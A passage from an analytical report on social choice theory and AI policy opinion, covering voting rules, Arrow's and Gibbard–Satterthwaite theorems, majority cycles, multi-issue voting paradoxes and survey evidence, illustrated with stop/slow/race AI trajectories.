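The majority can exaggerate too. Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its true vector. If the two groups settle on reports that neither wants to change, the majority wins every dispute. With a 30% minority, such reports exist only if the angle is below about 155°.

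The results on misreporting are better read as a warning about future uses than as a criticism of the Moral Machine data. Visitors to the website answered about 14 dilemmas each and had little reason to lie, since they didn't know the average or the size of any group. Real populations also aren't made up of two uniform blocs. Feffer and colleagues say the problems remain when views vary within groups, but their proofs don't cover that case.

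There is some evidence from real answers, however. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) trained a separate model on Moral Machine answers from each of 197 countries, and one combined model on an equal number of answers from every country. In 84% of 100 decisions designed to provoke disagreement, the combined model chose the option with the most support among the country models. Pooling answers therefore also favoured the most popular views, though it isn't quite the same as averaging weights.

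Noothigattu and colleagues tested their average by comparing it with a Borda count of individual preferences, and the two agreed in 98.2% of choices between two outcomes. With only two outcomes, though, a Borda count picks whichever one the majority prefers. The test is therefore evidence that the average works as a fast substitute for a majority vote, but not that it is a fair compromise.

Taking the median of each weight wouldn't help the minority. In Feffer and colleagues' two-group population, the medians are the majority's weights, so the majority wins every dispute. If the weights of one randomly chosen person were used instead, the minority would win 30% of disputes on average and nobody would have a reason to lie, but everyone would have a stranger's values imposed on them. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) still describes the mean as the default method in this field, and proposes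 a rule that would give groups influence in proportion to their size.

### What to publish beside each figure

Each of these summaries has a use, and each needs a different companion figure:

| Summary | What it is good for | What to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those with a view | Forecasting a vote if the unsure stay at home | The share who were unsure, and the result for everyone |
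| Mean | Decisions in which the size of each answer matters, such as expected losses | The median and the standard deviation |
| Median | Finding a middle answer that a few extreme ones can't move | The mean, and the share of people far from the middle |
| Merged category | Showing which side is larger | The strong and mild answers separately |
| Net score | Comparing many topics quickly | The positive, negative, neutral and unsure shares |
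| Averaged weights | Making many decisions fast | How often each group gets its way |

The companion figure can be brief. In the summary line of *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, for example, Kennedy (2026) adds that many people are unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them.

Pollsters should also publish the full table of answers with the exact question wording. Annenberg labels its question on China as "relations" between the two countries in its May edition, but labels the same results "competition" in its August edition. A positive effect could mean less rivalry under the first label or an American lead under the second, so the answers of the 5% who expected one are hard to interpret without the original question.

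A full table also lets readers catch mistakes. Eom and colleagues write in their summary that 84.2% of Republicans consider AI at least somewhat beneficial for society, but the answers in their table add up to 75.6%.

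## Choosing a voting rule when there are three or more options

Even with a complete and honest record of what everyone wants, somebody has to choose a rule that turns it into one result. May's theorem makes that choice fairly easy when there are two options, but with three or more, reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same ballots.

### Four ways of counting the same ballots

Suppose 100 citizens rank three AI trajectories: stopping development, slowing it down and racing ahead.

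| Voters | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Stop | Slow | Race |
| 35 | Race | Slow | Stop |
| 17 | Slow | Race | Stop |
| 8 | Slow | Stop | Race |

Plurality voting counts only first choices. Stop has 40, Race has 35 and Slow has 25, so the national position is to stop.

In a two-round runoff, which France uses to elect its president, the top two options go to a second vote if neither has a majority. Here, Slow drops out, and 17 of its 25 supporters prefer Race while eight prefer Stop, so Race wins by 52 votes to 48. With three options, instant runoff works the same way, but voters rank the options once instead of voting twice.

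Condorcet's method compares the options two at a time. Slow beats Stop by 60 to 40 because everyone except Stop's supporters prefers Slow, and it beats Race by 65 to 35 for the same reason. Slow is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other option in these comparisons.

The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each voter who ranks it first, 1 for second and 0 for third. Slow gets 50 points from its 25 supporters and 75 from everyone else, for a total of 125. Stop gets 80 from its supporters and 8 from the voters who rank it second, for a total of 88. Race gets 70 from its supporters and 17 from the voters who rank it second, for a total of 87.

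A government could therefore announce any of the three options as the people's choice without misreporting any ballots. Stop has the weakest claim. It wins under plurality because its opponents split their first choices, but 60 voters prefer slowing down to stopping, and 52 prefer racing to stopping.

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes an election in which three voting rules would have produced three different winners. In the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont, the Republican had the most first-choice votes, the Progressive won the instant runoff, and the Democrat was the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would have beaten every rival head to head. In a 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the House of Representatives, the Republican Nick Begich was the Condorcet winner but was eliminated first because he had the fewest first-choice votes of the three candidates.

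Such cases are unusual. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) found that instant runoff almost always elected the Condorcet winner. Plurality does much worse. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries to work out how voters ranked the parties or candidates. The largest party was the Condorcet winner in only 61% of parliamentary elections under proportional representation. The figure for presidential elections was 79%. Vicente Fox, who won Mexico's 2000 presidential election, would have lost to each of his main rivals one against one, just as Stop does here.

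One argument for plurality is that a Condorcet winner may have few enthusiastic supporters. In the 2017 Dutch election, the liberal party D66 would have beaten every other party in a one-on-one vote, but it won about 12% of the actual vote. In the AI example, only a quarter of citizens put Slow first. Whether that matters depends on whether a national position should have strong backing from some people or be tolerable to most.

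The Borda count and Condorcet's method usually agree. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, 93.4% of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. But suppose 60 voters rank Race, Slow, Stop and the other 40 rank Slow, Stop, Race. Race is the Condorcet winner because a majority ranks it first, yet Slow wins the Borda count by 140 points to 120. Supporters of the Borda count would say that the 40 object to racing more strongly than the 60 object to slowing down. The ballots are only weak evidence of that, since voters may rank an option last whether they mildly dislike it or are horrified by it.

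### A majority cycle

In the first electorate there was at least a Condorcet winner. A second one has none:

| Voters | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Stop | Slow | Race |
| 33 | Slow | Race | Stop |
| 32 | Race | Stop | Slow |

Stop beats Slow by 67 to 33, Slow beats Race by 68 to 32, and Race beats Stop by 65 to 35. This is a *majority cycle*, in which the majority preferences form no consistent ranking even though every voter has one. Whichever option the government adopts, about two thirds of citizens prefer the option that beats it.

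The last group could have sensible reasons for preferring either extreme to the compromise, even though that may look odd. These voters think a slowdown would let a rival country take the lead while the dangerous systems stayed in development. They would rather win the race, and if the country isn't going to try, they would rather remove the danger altogether.

In a cycle, whoever sets the order of votes can choose the result. If parliament first votes between Stop and Slow, Stop wins and then loses to Race. If it starts with Slow and Race, Slow wins and then loses to Stop. If it starts with Race and Stop, Race wins and then loses to Slow. The option that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows how people will vote can make a favourite win by putting it last.

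A rule that counts all the ballots at once avoids this problem. Plurality, the runoff and the Borda count would all pick Stop here, though under Borda Stop gets 102 points to 101 for Slow and 97 for Race. Rules such as Ranked Pairs also pick Stop, because they resolve a three-way cycle by ignoring the narrowest of the three majorities. But here that means ignoring the 65 voters out of 100 who prefer Race to Stop.

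Even voting methods designed to resolve cycles can pick different winners. In a 2021 Minneapolis city council election, three candidates formed a cycle. Ranked Pairs and two similar rules would have elected Robin Wonsley Worlobah, who also won the actual count, while the method that Todd and Volić propose would have elected Yusra Arab.

### Arrow's theorem

It's natural to hope that a cleverer rule would avoid these difficulties. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that none can, if the rule has to meet five conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets them out under these technical names:

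- Unrestricted domain. The rule works for any rankings that voters might hold. Three voters ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 different profiles, and the rule needs an answer for each.
- Social ordering. The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto. If every voter prefers Slow to Race, the collective ranking puts Slow above Race.
- Non-dictatorship. No single voter's strict preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else thinks.
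- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

With three or more options and at least two voters, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs of options meets all of them except social ordering, which it violates whenever the results form a cycle.

The Borda count breaks only independence. In the first electorate, Stop finished ahead of Race by 88 points to 87. If two of the 17 voters who rank Slow, Race, Stop had swapped their first two choices, Race would have had 89 points and overtaken Stop, even though no voter had changed how they ranked Stop against Race.

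Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions must have a dictator. Leaving ties aside, his first proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose every voter ranks Slow either first or last. Then the country must rank it first or last too. If the country instead ranked Stop, Slow, Race, let every voter who prefers Stop to Race swap those two. Slow is at one end of every ballot, so nobody's view of Slow against either rival changes. By independence, the country still puts Stop above Slow and Slow above Race, and therefore Stop above Race. But every voter now prefers Race to Stop, so the country must put Race above Stop, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out Race, Slow, Stop.
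2. Start with everyone ranking Slow last, so that the country does as well. Then move Slow from last to first on one ballot at a time. By the end, everyone ranks it first, and so does the country. Since Slow can never be in the middle, there must be one voter, say Dana, whose change takes it from last to first in the collective ranking.
3. Now let Dana rank Stop, Slow, Race. Leave Slow where it was on the other ballots, but let those voters put Stop and Race in any order. Everyone compares Stop with Slow as they did just before Dana's change, when the country ranked Slow last, so Stop is above Slow. Everyone compares Slow with Race as they did just after it, when the country ranked Slow first, so Slow is above Race. The country must therefore rank Stop above Race, even if everyone but Dana disagrees. By independence, this holds wherever Slow stands on the ballots. Swapping the names shows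 that Dana also gets her way when she prefers Race to Stop.
4. Repeating the argument with Race as the option that moves shows that some voter decides between Stop and Slow. In step 2, Dana's change reversed the country's ranking of those two while all the other ballots stayed the same, so that voter must be Dana. The same reasoning covers Slow and Race, which makes her a dictator.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet the conditions for every possible electorate, but that doesn't mean every vote goes wrong. In the first electorate, majorities rank Slow above Race and Race above Stop, with no cycle.

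Independence is the most disputed of the five. When comparing two options, a rule must ignore how people rank the others, even when those others are on the ballot and the rankings might be informative. People's preferences between two options can also seem to change when a third disappears. *Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006) discusses an example from the political scientist Gerry Mackie, in which a woman prefers a cold war to disarmament while a hot war is possible, because disarming would amount to surrender. If a hot war is no longer possible, she prefers disarmament. Dowding replies that her preferences are consistent, because "disarmament" means something different in the two cases. "Stop" on an AI ballot is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean stopping alone or under a treaty.

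### Strategic voting

So far all the voters have voted honestly, but voters can sometimes get a better result by not voting for their favourite. In the runoff, the 40 supporters of Stop ended up with Race, their last choice. If eight of them had voted for Slow in the first round, Race would have had 35 votes, Slow 33 and Stop 32. Slow would then have reached the second round and beaten Race by 65 to 35.

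Under plurality, the 17 voters who rank Slow, Race, Stop have a reason to do the same. If six of them vote for Race instead of Slow, Race beats Stop by 41 to 40.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that no better rule removes the problem entirely. If a rule picks one winner from voters' rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either the rule has a dictator or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard also proved a wider version that covers ballots with scores or grades. If more than two options can win and there is no dictator, the best way to fill in a ballot can depend on how other people vote.

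Lying can also backfire. Under the Borda count, supporters of Stop and supporters of Race might both rank Slow last to hurt their strongest competitor. If all 75 do so, Slow falls from 125 points to 50, Stop gets 123 and Race wins with 127. Slow finishes last even though it is the only option that beats each of the others one against one, and the Stop supporters have helped their last choice win. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda is said to have answered this objection by saying that his scheme was for honest people.

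An organiser can remove the incentive to vote dishonestly by offering only two options, because a voter then gains nothing by backing the one she likes less. With three options, the organiser could instead draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice. In the first electorate, this would give Stop a 40% chance, Race 35% and Slow 25%. Everyone could safely vote honestly, but few people would accept a lottery to set national policy on AI.

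Strategic voting matters more in a binding referendum than in an ordinary poll. A respondent who expects the poll to have little effect has little reason to work out which false answer would help. Respondents would have more reason to do so if governments began to act directly on polls.

### Single-peaked preferences and the median voter

Arrow's theorem assumes that a voting rule must handle every possible combination of rankings. But majority voting works well when voters' rankings follow a certain kind of pattern. The best-known example is *single-peaked preferences*, which the economist Duncan Black analysed in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie on a line that everyone recognises, and each voter has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they lie from that point in either direction.

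The first electorate's preferences fit a line running from Stop through Slow to Race. Supporters of Stop prefer Slow to Race, supporters of Race prefer Slow to Stop, and supporters of Slow may rank either Stop or Race second. Preferences over three options fit such a line as long as nobody ranks the middle option last.

Black proved that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority votes between pairs always produce a ranking without cycles. The top option is the favourite of the *median voter*, the person in the middle when voters are ordered along the line by their favourites. The median voter and everyone to her right prefer her favourite to any option on its left, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to options on its right. With an even number of voters, ties are possible, but in the first electorate the 50th and 51st voters along the line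 both favour Slow, so Slow wins without a tie.

If the rule is to adopt the median favourite, this pattern also removes the incentive to vote strategically. A supporter of Race is already counted on the Race side of the median, so claiming a different favourite could only leave the result unchanged or move it away from Race.

The second electorate isn't single-peaked on any line, because whichever of the three options goes in the middle, about a third of voters rank it last.

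The main weakness of this solution is that nobody can require voters to hold the preferences it needs. It can still work with some exceptions. Suppose some of the 35 Race supporters in the first electorate come to think that slowing down is worse than stopping. If nine of them do, Slow still beats Stop by 51 to 49. If 11 do, Stop beats Slow by 51 to 49, while Slow still beats Race and Race still beats Stop, which makes a cycle. So the result depends heavily on how Race supporters rank the other two options. Discussion might lead more voters to rank the options in a way that fits the line, but adding further issues to the vote can mean that the options no longer fit on one line.

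### Comparing strengths of preference

Arrow's framework uses only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. In 1970, Amartya Sen extended the framework to let a rule use strengths of preference as well. He found that measuring these strengths for each person separately doesn't escape Arrow's impossibility result unless the measurements can also be compared between people.

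Suppose the voters in the cycle score each option from 0 to 10. Each voter gives their favourite 10 and their last choice 0. For their second choices, the Stop group gives Slow 5, the Slow group gives Race 9, and the Race group gives Stop 2. The totals are 617 for Race, 505 for Slow and 414 for Stop, so the totals rank the options without a cycle and Race wins.

Suppose that people in the Stop group have twice as much at stake as everyone else, perhaps because they expect to lose their livelihoods. Doubling their scores raises Stop to 764 and Slow to 680, so Stop wins. The ballots don't show whether the doubling is right, because a 10 is just the top of each person's own scale. Someone has to decide how to compare what different citizens have at stake, and that decision can determine the national position.

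Having voters grade each option, for example as "good", "acceptable", "poor" or "terrible", partly gets around this. The option with the highest median grade wins, and with an odd number of voters this rule meets versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. Suppose every group in the cycle grades its favourite "good" and its last choice "terrible". The Stop group grades Slow, its second choice, "acceptable", while the other two groups grade their second choices "poor". The median grade is then "acceptable" for Slow and "poor" for both Stop and Race, so Slow wins.

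Grading still requires people to mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable". If their standards for each grade differ widely, the grades are no more informative than rankings, and a problem closely related to Arrow's returns. The winner can also lose a head-to-head vote, as Slow would here, since 67 of the 100 voters prefer Stop. Still, Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover ballots of this kind.

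### Riker and Mackie on the popular will

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker concluded that there is no popular will for a vote to measure. Dowding distinguishes two arguments for this. The first is that different rules can give different winners from the same preferences, and nobody can test which winner is correct because there is no independent record of the popular will. Riker called results arbitrary in this sense, which doesn't mean random. The second is that voters can misreport their preferences and organisers can manipulate the list or order of options, so a result may not reflect what people want.

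Riker still favoured elections because they let voters remove officials who governed badly, and removing them doesn't require the result to express a common will. On this view, citizens could vote out a government whose AI policy they disliked, but no referendum could establish what the nation wanted instead.

Mackie (2003) replies in *New dimensions*, a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, that cycles are very unlikely and have no practical importance. By Mackie's account, Riker suggested in 1958 that cycles were common but hard to detect. Riker later accepted that they rarely arose by themselves, but argued that politicians created them on major issues by introducing new options. His examples included a cycle that he thought had helped to cause the American Civil War. Mackie re-examined each of Riker's cases and concluded that Riker was mistaken about all of them.

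Dowding finds this historical work convincing but Mackie's theory less so. Mackie favours the Borda count because it is sensitive to people who put an option last. In Dowding's version of one of Mackie's examples, a reception can serve only one drink. Five guests from a business school want beer, and four teetotal theologians rank it last. Beer wins under majority voting and coffee wins under the Borda count. But when Dowding adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka, all of which the theologians rank below beer, beer wins the Borda count by 61 points to 56. The theologians still have nothing to drink, so the count wasn't really measuring how much they minded beer.

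Riker's first argument is strong against anyone who treats one rule's result as the voice of the people, but it is weaker when there is a Condorcet winner. In the first electorate, a government could say that a majority prefers slowing down to each of the other two options. That is true whichever rule it uses and whatever order it holds the votes in. It couldn't say this of any option in the second electorate.

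His second argument is harder to dismiss. The 11 ballots that created a cycle in the first electorate would look the same whether those voters truly thought a half-measure was worst or were trying to defeat the compromise. But Mackie makes the good point that someone who wants to create a cycle needs to know what voters want, so Riker can't hold both that manipulation is everywhere and that preferences are unknowable.

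Some writers even see an advantage in cycles. If every majority can lose to another, today's losers may win next time, which gives them some protection against a permanent majority.

### How often cycles occur

One way to estimate how often cycles occur is to assume that voters fill in their ballots at random, as *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) does. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters can produce 216 combinations of ballots. Twelve of these produce a cycle, so if each ranking is equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 5.6%.

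For a very large electorate, the chance rises to about 8.8%. Two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles, so the chance would be 25% if the three majority votes were independent, like coin tosses. They aren't independent, because a voter who prefers Stop to Slow and Slow to Race must also prefer Stop to Race. This reduces the chance to 1/4 − (3/(2π)) arcsin(1/3), or about 0.088. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows.

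Real voters don't choose at random, and cycles in large elections are much rarer than this:

| Votes examined | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| National elections in 59 countries, from surveys | 253 | 1 (0.4%) |
| Online polls, mostly small | 22,309 | 26% |

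The figures for national elections are from Barbaro and Kurella, and the others are from Todd and Volić. The one national cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They also checked all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates within each election and found cycles in five.

One of the two American cases was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) found only one earlier documented case in an American ranked-choice election, in Minneapolis. Even the Minneapolis cycle might have disappeared if voters could have ranked all five candidates.

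The online polls are the main exception. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options, and the rest were probably similar. Ties are likely with so few ballots, and a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner even if there is no cycle. The 26% is therefore an upper limit on the share of polls with a cycle at the top.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the rarity of cycles to a loose form of single-peakedness. In large surveys, nearly every ranking has some supporters, so preferences are almost never perfectly single-peaked. But voters mostly rate parties by how close they are on a left–right scale, and few rank the party in the middle last. In the 2017 Dutch survey, two of the three head-to-head margins were small: D66 led one rival by only 15 respondents, and another majority was only eight. Even so, random error was very unlikely to have hidden a cycle, because only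 about 5% of respondents held the ranking that would have helped create one.

This strongly supports Mackie on parties and candidates. It is much weaker evidence about policies, particularly new ones that voters haven't yet learned to place on a familiar scale. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined many other kinds of ranking, including sports results. Overall, 86% had an option that beat all the others, but only 37% of the city rankings did. In another 28% of the city rankings, some city lost to no other but did not beat them all. In the remaining third or so, every city lost to at least one other.

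### Evidence on how people would rank AI policies

A search found no survey that asks people to rank AI policies from best to worst. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one of the closest, showed people in seven countries hypothetical proposals that put either innovation or safety first, relied on public or private governance, and worked at the national or international level. This design is good for measuring how much each feature adds to a proposal's support. But it doesn't show how any one person would rank stopping, slowing and racing, so it can't reveal a cycle among them.

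*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured Americans' support for slowing AI down and for banning advanced AI on two separate scales, so a respondent could agree with both. Comparing her two scores would roughly show which she preferred, but the survey had no matching scale for speeding AI up.

A cycle among the three broad trajectories seems unlikely on current evidence. In the September 2026 CBS News poll, most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. If more than half of citizens put slowing first, it wins under plurality, the runoff and Condorcet's method, whatever their second choices are. But if "slow" were divided into several policies, none might be the first choice of a majority, and the result would then depend on second choices.

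Pollsters could find out cheaply by asking people to rate each trajectory from 0 to 10 and converting the ratings into rankings, as Barbaro and Kurella did for parties. In German data that included both ratings and direct rankings, the two matched closely. The most useful figure would be the number of people at each extreme who rate the compromise below the opposite extreme. In the first electorate here, 11 such people among the 35 supporters of racing were enough to leave the country without a Condorcet winner.

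## Voting on several AI policies at once

A country's position on AI usually combines several policies, such as licences for the largest models, liability for the harm they cause, public investment, limits on chip exports and a treaty with other countries. Even if a majority supports each policy, a majority may not support the whole package, and the way a country combines its votes can decide which package it gets.

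### What importance ratings leave out

In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, about eight in ten adults said human control of AI should be a high priority for the government, and about half said the same of innovation. According to Fortune, about eight in ten also gave high priority to protecting workers, and most did so for limiting environmental harm and growing the economy.

If 80% of people rated human control highly and 50% rated innovation highly, at least 30% must have rated both highly. Their answers don't show whether they would support a licensing law that made AI safer but delayed new products. Even someone who rates control above innovation might accept slightly less control in return for much more innovation.

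Some pollsters ask about the trade-off directly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) reports that a majority still chose stricter rules when the question mentioned that America might lose its lead. But both questions set only two goals against each other, while a real law affects several at once.

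A *conjoint survey* handles this by asking people to choose between whole proposals whose features vary at random. Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg describe one in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the survey mentioned in the previous section. Its proposals differed in their aim (safety or innovation), who wrote the rules (governments or technology firms) and whether they applied nationally or internationally. In December 2025, 14,239 people each judged nine pairs. A respondent might have to give up something they wanted when choosing between national safety rules written by firms and international innovation rules written by governments.

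People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. These figures include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The gaps for who wrote the rules and where they applied were only about a quarter as large. On average, then, people would accept both a regulator and a level of regulation they liked less to get safety rules, which importance ratings couldn't have revealed.

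Respondents picked the first proposal listed 55.8% of the time, so many of them probably didn't think hard. Being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as aiming at safety did. Because the proposals' features were assigned at random, this habit doesn't bias the comparison between features.

A bigger limitation is that the results mix how many people prefer something with how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 40 out of 100 people care only about a policy's aim and always choose innovation over safety. The other 60 prefer safety but care more about who writes the rules and where they apply, so the aim decides their choice only when the proposals match on everything else. In a survey designed like this one, that happens in a quarter of the pairs with different aims. In the other pairs, the 60 choose based on the other features, which leads them to the safety proposal half the time. Safety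 then wins only 37.5% of the choices between different aims, although 60% of people prefer it.

### A winning package that nobody voted for

Suppose three equal groups vote separately on three measures:

| Group | Licensing | Liability | Export limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second third | Yes | No | Yes |
| Last third | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes, 2 to 1 | Passes, 2 to 1 | Passes, 2 to 1 |

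The country adopts all three measures, but nobody voted for all three. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) analyse this kind of result in *The paradox of multiple elections*.

A package that nobody chose can still be a reasonable compromise if voters simply want to win on as many measures as possible. Brams and colleagues prove that voting on each measure separately selects the package that matches the most individual answers. Here, adopting everything matches six of the nine answers, while adopting only licensing and liability matches five.

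But suppose everyone voted for two measures because they thought AI companies could bear two new burdens but not three. Separate votes would then impose a package every voter considers too heavy.

Every measure in a package can win a large majority even if no voter wants the whole package. Suppose voters fall into five equal groups, and each group opposes a different one of five measures. Every measure then passes with 80% of the vote, though every voter opposes one of them.

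Brams and colleagues found an example in about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in 1990, when Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. No voter in the county chose the winning side on all 28, which is unsurprising given the more than 268 million possible combinations. Three of the propositions, all on borrowing for environmental projects, are a more revealing example. The county voted yes, no and yes, but fewer than 6% of voters chose that combination, while 26% voted yes to all three and 25% voted no to all three.

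Legislatures can do the same. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18% of members voted for both. The budget passed with no Republican votes, while the trade agreement relied on them.

The majority cycles in the previous section are a special case of majorities giving inconsistent answers to separate propositions. If voters are asked separately whether they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a majority can say yes to each, even though no voter with a consistent ranking would say yes to all three.

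One remedy is to let people vote on packages of measures. Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters approve as many packages as they like, or rank them under the Borda count. Three measures make eight packages, which is manageable, but five make 32, and few voters would want to rank that many.

### When one answer depends on another

A person's preferences are *separable* if their answer on one issue stays the same whatever happens on the others, and *linked* otherwise. Someone with linked preferences might want their country to slow AI development only if a treaty makes rival countries slow down too.

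Suppose a voter values a slowdown with a treaty at 10, no slowdown at 0 and a slowdown without a treaty at −10. The only question on the ballot is whether the country should slow down. She should vote yes if she thinks a treaty is more likely than not. If she puts its chances at 40%, she votes no, and her vote counts the same as that of someone who would oppose a slowdown under any conditions.

Linked preferences may be common on this question. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether to slow down to reduce that risk if that could mean falling behind other countries. Some of those who objected would presumably accept a slowdown that also bound China.

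Lundgren and Tallberg found little sign that the effect of one feature in their survey depended on another. Combining safety with government authority, for example, added only 1.3 points beyond their separate effects, which could be chance. But this is an average, so it could hide opposite effects in different people. They also asked whether regulation should be international, which is a different question from whether rivals would obey it.

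Organisers can sometimes solve the problem by holding the votes one after another. Suppose 60 out of 100 people want a slowdown only with a treaty, and 40 never want one. If the country first settles whether there will be a treaty, everyone knows the answer when they vote on the slowdown. The slowdown passes by 60 to 40 if there is a treaty and loses unanimously if there isn't. Organisers could also ask a single question about slowing down "if China signs a treaty to do the same".

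Ordering the votes is harder when people's views on each measure depend on the outcome of the other, as when some people want a treaty only if their own country has already agreed to slow down. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* shows that voting on one measure at a time can produce a package that every voter ranks near the bottom, even when voters know one another's preferences and foresee how each vote will affect the next. Changing the order can't always prevent this.

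### Choosing parties instead of policies

Most countries settle most policies by electing parties, and this can produce the opposite result from voting on the issues. Suppose a Caution party and a Speed party disagree about licensing, export limits and a treaty. The table shows which party each group of voters agrees with on each issue, assuming that people vote for the party they agree with more often:

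| Share of voters | Licensing | Export limits | Treaty | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Speed | Caution | Caution | Caution |
| 20% | Caution | Speed | Caution | Caution |
| 20% | Caution | Caution | Speed | Caution |
| 40% | Speed | Speed | Speed | Speed |
| Majority | Speed, 60% | Speed, 60% | Speed, 60% | Caution, 60% |

The Caution party wins the election with 60% of the vote, even though on each issue 60% of voters side with its opponent. In 1976 Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt named this *Ostrogorski's paradox*, after Moisei Ostrogorski, a political scientist who wanted temporary single-issue groups to replace permanent parties.

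If three referendums replaced the election, the Speed side would win all three. The first three groups, which together make up 60% of voters, would each be on the losing side in two of them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that a majority of people can be on the losing side most of the time.

The example also depends on voters caring equally about all three issues. If the first group cared most about licensing, it would vote for the Speed party, and the election result would match the referendum results.

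Neither paradox can occur if the majorities on the issues average at least three quarters of voters. If more than half of voters disagreed with the majority on more than half of the issues, more than a quarter of all individual answers would be on the losing side. A party that wins an election can therefore claim support for its AI policies more safely if polls show 80% in favour of each than if they show 55%.

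Even without a paradox, a win for either party in an American election would be weak evidence that voters endorsed its plans for AI. Asked which party they trusted more to handle AI, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither, according to Labow.

### Majority votes in two dimensions

The median voter result in the previous section requires options that fit on one line. Suppose instead that a country must choose both how strict its rules for AI companies should be and how much public money to spend on AI, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana, Ben and Chloe, the three citizens from the start of the report, have these favourites:

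- Ana wants strict rules and modest spending (8, 4).
- Ben wants moderate rules and as much spending as possible (5, 10).
- Chloe wants light rules and modest spending (2, 4).

Each of them likes a policy less the further it lies from their favourite, measured in a straight line. The country starts at (5, 6) and votes on one new proposal at a time:

| Policy | Distance from Ana | Distance from Ben | Distance from Chloe | Who prefers it to the policy above |
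|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6), the start | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | |
| (3, 7) | 5.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | Ben and Chloe |
| (8, 9) | 5.0 | 3.2 | 7.8 | Ana and Ben |
| (5, 10) | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | Ben and Chloe |
| (5, 1) | 4.2 | 9.0 | 4.2 | Ana and Chloe |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one. If Ben controls the order and stops after three votes, he gets his favorite policy, (5, 10), which Ana and Chloe would have rejected if he had proposed it at the start. A fourth vote moves the country to (5, 1), which all three like less than the policy they began with.

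In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that if voters prefer policies closer to their favourites and no policy is unbeatable, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Two voters are indifferent between a policy and its mirror image across the line joining their favourites, so both would vote to replace the policy with one slightly closer to that line than the mirror image. By switching between pairs of voters, whoever sets the order of votes can move policy further and further from the voters' favourites.

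An unbeatable policy rarely exists in two or more dimensions. The economist Charles Plott identified the conditions for one in 1967. With an odd number of voters and no two sharing a favourite, the policy has to be one voter's favourite, and the other voters have to form pairs whose members want to move it in exactly opposite directions. If Ben's favourite were (5, 4), halfway between Ana's and Chloe's, no proposal could beat it, because any change would be worse for Ben and at least one of the others. If he wanted slightly more spending than they did, every policy could be beaten.

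Felsenthal (2010) notes in *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* that parliaments commonly vote on versions of a bill this way, two at a time.

### Why real legislatures are steadier

Parliaments don't wander across every possible policy in this way, partly because politicians look ahead. If Chloe sees that accepting (3, 7) will lead to (5, 10), she can join Ana in voting against (3, 7), and the country stays at (5, 6).

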